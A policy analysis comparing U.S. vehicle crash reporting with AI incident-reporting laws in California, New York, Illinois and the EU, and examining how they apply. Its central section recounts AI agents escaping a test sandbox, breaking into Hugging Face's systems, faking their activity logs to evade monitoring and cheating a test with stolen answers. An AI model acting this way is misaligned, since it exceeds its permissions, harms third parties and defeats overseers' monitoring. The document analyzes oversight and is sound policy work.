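Two Waymo crashes in Atlanta show how the tracks work. In September 2026, a car drove into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, according to a copy of the report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A passenger alleged a moderate injury, but Waymo filed under the monthly track. In October, a pickup truck's trailer scraped another stationary Waymo. The passenger alleged only minor injuries but went to hospital, so the five-day deadline applied, according to a second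 report copied by The Machine Record. The less serious alleged injury therefore had the shorter deadline, but it is easier to establish whether someone went to hospital than how severe an injury is.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. The agency has told companies not to expect it to keep anything else confidential except personal information.

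A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The fine for one missing report would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, or 100 days for 50 missing reports if each counted separately. Actual penalties have been much smaller. Cruise, for example, paid $1.5 million for omitting from its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

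### The 2025 cuts and the 2026 renewal

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. It replaced a stricter one, under which companies had one day to report a death, a trip to hospital or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to file an update. NHTSA also stopped requiring:

- reports of Level 2 crashes whose only qualifying outcome was a tow-away;
- reports of minor ADS crashes in which another vehicle did the hitting;
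- separate reports of the same crash from several companies, unless they know different things;
- monthly filings from companies with nothing to report.

Dropping the one-day deadline was probably a smaller loss than it sounds. NHTSA says that it often did not begin following up for several days, and that companies usually contacted it directly after an especially serious crash. The one-day rule also required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. The tow-away change is harder to defend, because a Level 2 car can be wrecked without an air bag going off or anyone going to hospital, and NHTSA may now never learn of the crash.

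The 2026 renewal did not change the order. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information from the public, and the approval of March 2023 lasted three years. NHTSA requested another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May. Most of the 14 comments it had received supported the extension and also asked for changes, which NHTSA declined to make. The agency plans a separate rulemaking to turn the order into a regulation. The reporting duty will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA issues that regulation or renews the order again.

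Level 2 systems that steer while the driver's hands stay on the wheel were available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025. The Alliance, a trade body, reasonably argues that a reporting regime covering most new cars should go through public rulemaking instead of an order that NHTSA can issue alone. It also wants Level 2 dropped from the order, arguing that NHTSA can rely on consumer complaints and older reporting rules. NHTSA answers that Level 2 reports have informed many investigations. The older rules are a poor substitute because companies file under them only quarterly and the reports don't identify which vehicles had automation.

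The system is cheap for a national safety programme. NHTSA expects companies to file about 9,600 reports and updates a year and to spend two hours on each, or roughly 19,200 hours in total, down from 31,300 under the previous version. It estimates that this labour would cost companies about $2.4 million a year, and that its own initial screening would cost about $700,000, which pays for the equivalent of three full-time analysts. The Alliance considers the estimate for companies far too low because carmakers must sort through every crash claim to find the reportable ones, and they received about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims a year between 2018 and 2022. Even if the true cost were ten times NHTSA's estimate, it would be small for an industry that sells around 16 million vehicles a year in the United States.

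### Crash counts without miles

The crash counts published under the order don't include mileage, so they can make the safer company look worse. If one robotaxi company had 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another had 10 in one million, the first would look six times worse in the public data. But its crash rate would be 2 per million miles, one-fifth of the second company's 10.

Comparing ADS with Level 2 is even less informative. NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year and 3,700 for Level 2, although far more cars have Level 2. This is partly because companies must report minor ADS crashes but not minor Level 2 ones, and partly because robotaxis are on the road for much of the day and send detailed data to their operators. In earlier years, some companies also put crashes in the wrong category, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections.

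Several commenters asked the agency to collect mileage. It refused because it regards the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to rate companies, and because it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. This makes sense for a defect regulator, since a cluster of similar crashes is worth investigating even if nobody knows the rate. For example, three reports of robotaxis failing to stop for the same type of barrier would point to a fault regardless of how many miles the fleet had driven. But without mileage, others, such as cities and insurers, cannot use the federal data alone to tell which company is safer. California's 2026 rules do require mileage, so the burden of reporting it can't be prohibitive.

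The agency also declined to require companies to report near misses or to have their reports verified before filing. Verification would take time, and NHTSA wants to hear about a crash while the evidence is fresh. It looks for unreported crashes in police records, news stories and complaints, so it relies on other people noticing them.

### Crashes the manufacturer doesn't know about

A company can't report a crash that it doesn't know about, and the order does not require it to find out. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned about the one in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and about the one in Philadelphia after a month, when federal accident investigators contacted the company. Ford had a programme that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed the programme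 to transmit crash data.

A manufacturer whose cars report every air bag deployment will file more reports than one with poorer data and will appear less safe, which discourages manufacturers from collecting good data. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. If the first detects 95 of them and the second detects 30, the first will appear in the public record to have about three times as many crashes.

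Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that can receive data from its vehicles to identify crashes. It also objects to redacting crash narratives, which are often the most useful part of a report for outside researchers. NHTSA made neither change in the renewal, though it noted that its definition of notice already covers information from any source.

The same weakness matters more for AI, where there may be no police officer or bystander to tell the authorities what the developer missed.

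### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
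- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

"Catastrophic" here means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of the ways the law lists, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. The $1 billion threshold is a million times the $1,000 in NHTSA's order. If a model escaped control and destroyed $900 million of data without injuring anyone, its developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer.

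The fourth kind requires no harm, so it is effectively a near-miss rule, which NHTSA rejected for cars. The difference makes sense because near misses on the road are so common that reporting them all would overwhelm the agency, and crashes already provide plenty of evidence. Cases of a model successfully hiding its behaviour from its developer should be much rarer, and waiting for one to cause a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the law.

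However, this part of the definition requires the developer to judge whether the model "deceived" it and whether the episode demonstrates materially increased risk. An engineer who finds that an AI agent has deleted some log entries might call it deception or a bug, and only deception would lead to a report. NHTSA defined a crash in broad, objective terms so that companies would not have to make such judgments.

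A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The last field is valuable because some other duties start only at release. The statute does not require the form to cover the model's name or what the developer has done to fix the problem. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, whereas NHTSA requires updates to crash reports.

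Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

### Who sees the reports

California exempts the reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

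Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone repeat it, a risk that is small for crash narratives. But the permitted recipients do not include other frontier developers. Waymo's competitors can read about its crashes within weeks and check their own vehicles for the same fault. If one laboratory discovers that a common training method produces deceptive models, the others get no details through the reporting system and might wait a year for even an aggregated mention. Anonymity is also difficult when the law covers only five to eight companies, by Brookings' estimate. To avoid identifying anyone, the state may have to publish so little that researchers learn almost nothing.

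NHTSA can follow a crash report with an investigation and a recall, but SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to order changes to a model after an incident report. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report, but the penalty provision does not apply to them.

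### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which after amendment closely follows California's law, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. A first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. NHTSA's experience with its one-day rule is relevant to this shorter deadline. If New York's officials need a week to begin looking at a report, receiving it 12 days sooner than California requires will achieve little for an incident that is already over. Speed matters more if a model is still running or someone has just stolen its weights, and a 72-hour limit at least makes it possible for the state to help.

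Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports, and it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors with access to internal records could compare them with the company's reports, as NHTSA compares crash reports with police records, and find some incidents that nobody outside the company can otherwise see. Whether this works will depend on how deeply auditors can search. A review of written policies would reveal very little, because an unreported incident is more likely to appear in monitoring logs or staff messages.

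### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier developers, to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

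"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives deadlines for initial reports. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
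| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers get more time to report a death than a power cut, perhaps because the deadlines reflect how quickly a problem can spread. The harm from an attack on a power grid or a copied set of model weights may grow by the hour, while a developer may need days to establish whether its model contributed to a death.

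Developers that have signed the code must send an updated report at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. Under the code, the reports should identify the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, which is far more than the four items California requires. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it can dispute what counts as undue delay.

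The EU reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times SB 53's limit for a single violation. The Commission, which receives the reports, can also order a model withdrawn from the EU market.

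### Four events under all the rules

The table applies the rules to four invented events. It assumes that each AI model took more than 10^26 operations to train, that its developer is large and has signed the EU code, and that the New York and Illinois laws are already in effect.

| Event | NHTSA's order | SB 53 and the similar state laws | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi driving itself scrapes a parked car, causing $600 of damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report | No report |
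| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no known injury | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model in internal use falsifies its logs to hide from monitoring, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | No report | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Probably no report, unless it also causes a listed harm or a security breach |
| An AI agent at a water plant ignores commands to stop, and a worker dies | No report | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours to a Californian authority if there is still an imminent danger to life | Report within 10 days, or 2 if it seriously disrupts the water supply |

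The scraped car is the least serious of these events and the only one NHTSA would hear about. The order covers only vehicles, so this isn't a fault in it, but it illustrates how much easier it is to write a low reporting threshold for collisions.

The biggest gap in the American laws concerns stolen weights. A thief can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only once it leads to death or injury, perhaps months later and in another country. Someone would also have to connect the injury to the stolen copy. By then the state would have lost its best chance to warn potential victims. New York's legislature passed a broader definition that could have covered a theft without injury, but later amendments replaced it. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a similar question about whether harm to computer systems is reportable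 when nobody is hurt.

The third event has the opposite result. The EU's definition is based on harm, so it can miss a model that deceives its developer without causing harm. Combining the EU's rule on stolen weights with California's rule on deception would cover more than either system does alone. A developer that operates in both places could already prepare one internal process to meet both rules.

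### Incidents below the compute threshold

The analysis so far assumes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires no reports about models below that threshold, which include most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. If the agent at the water plant ran on such a model, SB 53 would not require its developer to report the worker's death to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute only encourages developers to report incidents involving these models. New York's law has the same gap.

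The threshold also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is obeying the law, because developers rarely publish exact training compute. If an incident with a well-known model became public and the state had received no report, outsiders would not know whether the developer had broken the law or had trained the model with compute just below the threshold, such as 9 × 10^25 operations. NHTSA's order doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check whether it lists a company and how it defines a crash.

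Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU, would cover more models, but the effect would be temporary. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset about two years of progress, or less than 16 months if they cut it to a sixth each year.

A low threshold is easier to justify for incident reporting than for permits or compulsory audits. The usual objection is that it burdens too many companies whose models pose little danger. Permits and audits cost these companies money even if nothing goes wrong, whereas most of the burden of reporting arises after an incident. Companies still have to monitor their models to notice incidents, just as carmakers have to sort through their claims. But a company that can't tell whether its model has contributed to a death should arguably spend more on monitoring.

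A simpler change would be to keep 10^26 as the threshold for which companies must report, but require those companies to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. The duty would then apply to the company, as NHTSA's does, and would cover its capable models trained with less compute. A laboratory that never exceeded 10^26 would still be exempt, and this will become more likely as training becomes more efficient.

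The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. This resembles NHTSA's power to add a company to its list of those that must report crashes. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

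## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: a test of the AI reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the intrusion injured no one. The incident was the first big public test of SB 53, which had been in force for about six months. California officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

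### Who noticed, and when

- In May, OpenAI detected irregular activity, as it later acknowledged, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.
- Between 9 and 13 July, the agents were active on the open internet and reached Hugging Face's servers. These dates appear in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.
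- Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack with its own test.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was unreleased.

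OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion eight days after it ended, well within the 15 days SB 53 allows for a report to the state, but it was slow to detect the problem. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

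Ford also learned of fatal BlueCruise crashes from outsiders. But a fatal crash always attracts attention, whereas this intrusion came to light because the victim was a technology company able to detect it. A smaller organisation might not have noticed. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website.

### SB 53, element by element

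*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the intrusion with SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, and the intrusion didn't cause enough to qualify. For instance, it was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

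That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements, and an incident must meet all three to qualify.

The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but perhaps they were just using every available means to finish the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs for monitoring, the incident probably meets this element.

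The second element requires the deception to have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, arguing that the test was meant to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since "this behavior" refers to the deception. KQED's reading would let a developer avoid reporting almost anything its models did during a test.

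The third element, that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the damage was limited and fell far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar loss the law is meant to address. One could reply that an agent able to break into a company unprompted might do far more damage to a different target. The statute also gives no baseline for measuring the increase. If OpenAI already knew how dangerous its models were, it could argue that the intrusion hadn't shown any increase in risk. A developer that had anticipated the danger might therefore have less to report than one that hadn't.

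Requiring all three elements makes a report unlikely even when each element is plausible. Suppose a company's lawyer treats the elements as independent and puts the chances of meeting them at 80%, 80% and 40%. The chance that the law requires a report is then about 26%.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their laws would have had the same difficulty if they had been in force.

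### The state's answer

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The spokesperson is right about the law's purpose. If criminals steal a laboratory's payroll records, ordinary data breach law covers it. In this incident, however, a developer's own models escaped its control and attacked another company, which is much closer to what a frontier AI law is for.

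Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood had published their evidence about the logs, so he may not have known how strong the case for deception was. The legislature's background paper described reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception, the only kind that could have applied.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance because incident reports are confidential.

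The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena list questions that matter for judging the intrusion: how hard the test environment was to escape, how long detection took, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. SB 53's short form doesn't require answers to any of them.

### Would the EU rules have required a report?

OpenAI probably had to report the intrusion under the EU's code of practice, which it has signed. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and an attack by a model on another company's servers fits that description well. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. If OpenAI became aware on 18 July, for example, its initial report was due by 23 July, two days after it told the public.

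The answer is less certain under the AI Act alone, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. An intrusion that the victim stopped within days may not count as serious harm to property. Taking personal data might have breached EU laws protecting fundamental rights, but in late July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. The Act also excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market, which could cover the unreleased model. OpenAI could not have made that argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

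The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so OpenAI would not have faced an immediate fine for staying silent in July. According to KQED, a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident.

### Who investigated

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate a serious road crash in the United States without the manufacturer's consent. It can subpoena records and witnesses, inspect the vehicle and test its parts. It cannot punish anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

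No American body has this role for AI. METR and Redwood had only the access that OpenAI granted. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security failures extended, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that they did a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

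These exclusions ruled out some questions that crash investigators would normally ask. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to Herzberg's death. Under terms like those METR and Redwood accepted, investigators could have described what the car did in the last few seconds before the crash, but not why Uber had allowed it on the road with so little supervision.

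The voluntary investigation did have the advantage of being faster. METR and Redwood published about six weeks after the intrusion, whereas the NTSB released preliminary facts about the Uber crash after two months and took 20 months to finish its work. An AI investigator would need the NTSB's legal powers, but it would have to publish much sooner because frontier developers would replace their models more than once in 20 months.

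The investigation also produced the evidence about falsified logs, on which the legal case for a report now largely depends. OpenAI could legally have refused to let anyone in to investigate.

### Learning from another company's accident

Aviation investigators try to make every airline learn from one airline's crash. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, an essay by Aleksandar Bauranov in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Afterwards, aviation agencies required airline pilots around the world to train for high-altitude stalls, and Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330 and A340 aircraft.

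Robotaxi regulation mostly lacks this step. Eight months after the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, a Waymo hit a metal barrier and tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it, scraping five parked vehicles. Both cars kept moving after an impact when they should have stopped. Bauranov explains that NHTSA can order a recall for a defect in vehicles of one design but cannot order every company to test for the same unsafe behaviour. He wants Congress to give it that power. Under his proposal, the agency would describe the hazard and set a deadline, and each operator would have to show that it had dealt with the problem in its own fleet.

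Frontier developers learned from each other in July without any such order. OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations, where it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, and Meta also disclosed incidents. A confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services would not have prompted the same review, so a reporting law on its own may do little to spread lessons between companies.

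### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation despite the gap in SB 53. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, Bonta was watching the industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. OpenAI had also made binding security commitments under an agreement with Bonta when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

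California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena gives the state a legal right, which METR and Redwood lacked, to records that the company would prefer to keep private. According to the state's complaint, however, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

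Bonta sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes two main claims: that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning that they endanger the community as a whole. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

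OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The penalties could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, and the total could then be far larger. Bonta also wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, which OpenAI would probably care about more than the penalties.

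The suit came about four months after the intrusion, and any order will take longer. The California DMV was able to suspend Cruise's permits 22 days after its crash because Cruise needed them to operate. Bonta has no similar permit to suspend, so he has to persuade a judge.

### OpenAI's proposal and the "moat"

On 21 August, before the attorney general's suit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. On 3 August,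 Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks.

This definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. It might miss the hijacked German website if nothing confidential was at risk there.

Critics suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the new costs could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had told Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

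The strength of this objection depends on which companies a rule covers. Suppose proper monitoring requires 20 staff at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. That is 6% of the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year on research and development, but only 0.06% for one that spends $10 billion. A rule that covered every developer could therefore do a lot to protect the largest from small rivals, while a rule that covered only the largest would do little. California can strengthen the law without giving large developers much protection from competition if it sets the size threshold carefully.

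### AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it remains unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold. The bill would resolve this by expanding the definition to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026.

Mowshowitz adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold for models to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The bill would also let the state stop a training run in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

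| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for models | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Also covers incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
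| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Independent checks | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| State power after an incident | No power to order changes to a model | Emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information |

The 24-hour deadline would have made only a modest difference in July. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until after the attack had ended, so it could not have reported their role during the attack. The state might have heard a few days before the public did. NHTSA also gained little from its own one-day deadline.

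The embedded evaluators could matter more. With access to the company's monitoring records, they might have asked about the irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. They could also keep asking about an event after the company had decided it wasn't worth reporting. Much would depend on how many evaluators skilled enough to read those records the state could recruit, since OpenAI's own staff either missed the warning signs or failed to act on them.

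An emergency order could not have stopped the intrusion, which ended before OpenAI linked it to its own test, but it could have controlled what happened next. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI made these decisions itself and could have reversed them at any time. Under AB 1, the state could have made the pause compulsory and asked for evidence of better containment before lifting it. Of the Californian proposals, this comes closest to the DMV's power to suspend a permit.

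Some of these ideas appeared in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The attorney general supports AB 1, but the legislature will not begin serious work on it until January 2027.

### Judging the risk before making the report

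A robotaxi company can decide whether to report a crash from a few facts in the vehicle's data. Under SB 53, whether a report is due can depend on a judgement about future risk. To decide whether it had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had to judge whether its agents had deceived it and what this implied about the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can settle such questions without more information, which incident reports are supposed to provide. They would still count deception and loss of control as reasons to report, but would not require them. An unexpected event, or one that reveals advanced hacking ability or a security failure, could be enough.

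A simple factual test might be whether a model had accessed another organisation's computer system without permission. The intrusion would clearly have met this test. The test would produce more reports, though probably not too many to read. If eight developers each had 80 incidents in a year, the state would receive 640 reports, about 7% of the number that NHTSA expects. Each would take longer to assess than a report of a scraped bumper, and some would be trivial. People would still argue about a few of the test's terms, such as whether an agent has "permission" to use a public web form. But these questions are narrower than whether an event demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

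NHTSA judges how serious a crash is after companies report it, when it can compare events across companies and ask for more data. SB 53 leaves the first judgement of an incident's seriousness to the developer, which has seen only its own incidents and may prefer not to report them.

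## Type approval: the 2026 UN regulation on driverless vehicles and checks on AI models before release

Regulators receive crash and incident reports after something has gone wrong, whereas type approval comes before a product goes on sale. In June 2026, a UN forum agreed the first worldwide rules for checking automated driving systems before sale. China's filing system is the nearest equivalent for general-purpose AI models. The EU has strong powers over models but no approval step, and the United States relies on developers' cooperation.

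### One set of rules for two legal systems

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle standards, voted for two instruments on 24 June 2026. Their technical requirements are largely the same and cover systems from Level 3 upwards. Their legal effects differ, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains:

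- UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and is meant for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that also suits self-certifying countries, and each government decides whether to write it into its own law.

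The binding regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the legal procedure takes longer. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. The official guidance on interpreting it may come later, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a possible vote in March. Authorities could receive their first applications before they have agreed on what the rules mean. The EU already has some experience, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set up a type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles.

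The United States took part in the drafting and supported the result, but that doesn't change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start a domestic process and give written reasons if it can't adopt the text. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*). US safety standards must by law be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and know whether it complies, but the UN text sets few numbers to test against. China told the forum that its national rules would build on the draft and add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

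### What a manufacturer must show

A traditional brake regulation sets a maximum stopping distance from a given speed, which a car either meets or doesn't. Nobody has found an equivalent for driving as a whole. Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

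The safety management system covers the vehicle's whole life, from design to operation on the road. Internal and external auditors check it periodically, and they examine the company more than the car. An auditor might ask how a remote operator's report of a near miss reaches the engineers, and who can take the fleet off the road without the sales department's approval.

The manufacturer must then test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but the manufacturer has to show that the results are credible. If a simulated car stops three metres sooner on a wet road than the real car does on a track, the simulated results for wet roads are unreliable until someone corrects the model. The authority can also run its own tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would allow these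 inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it.

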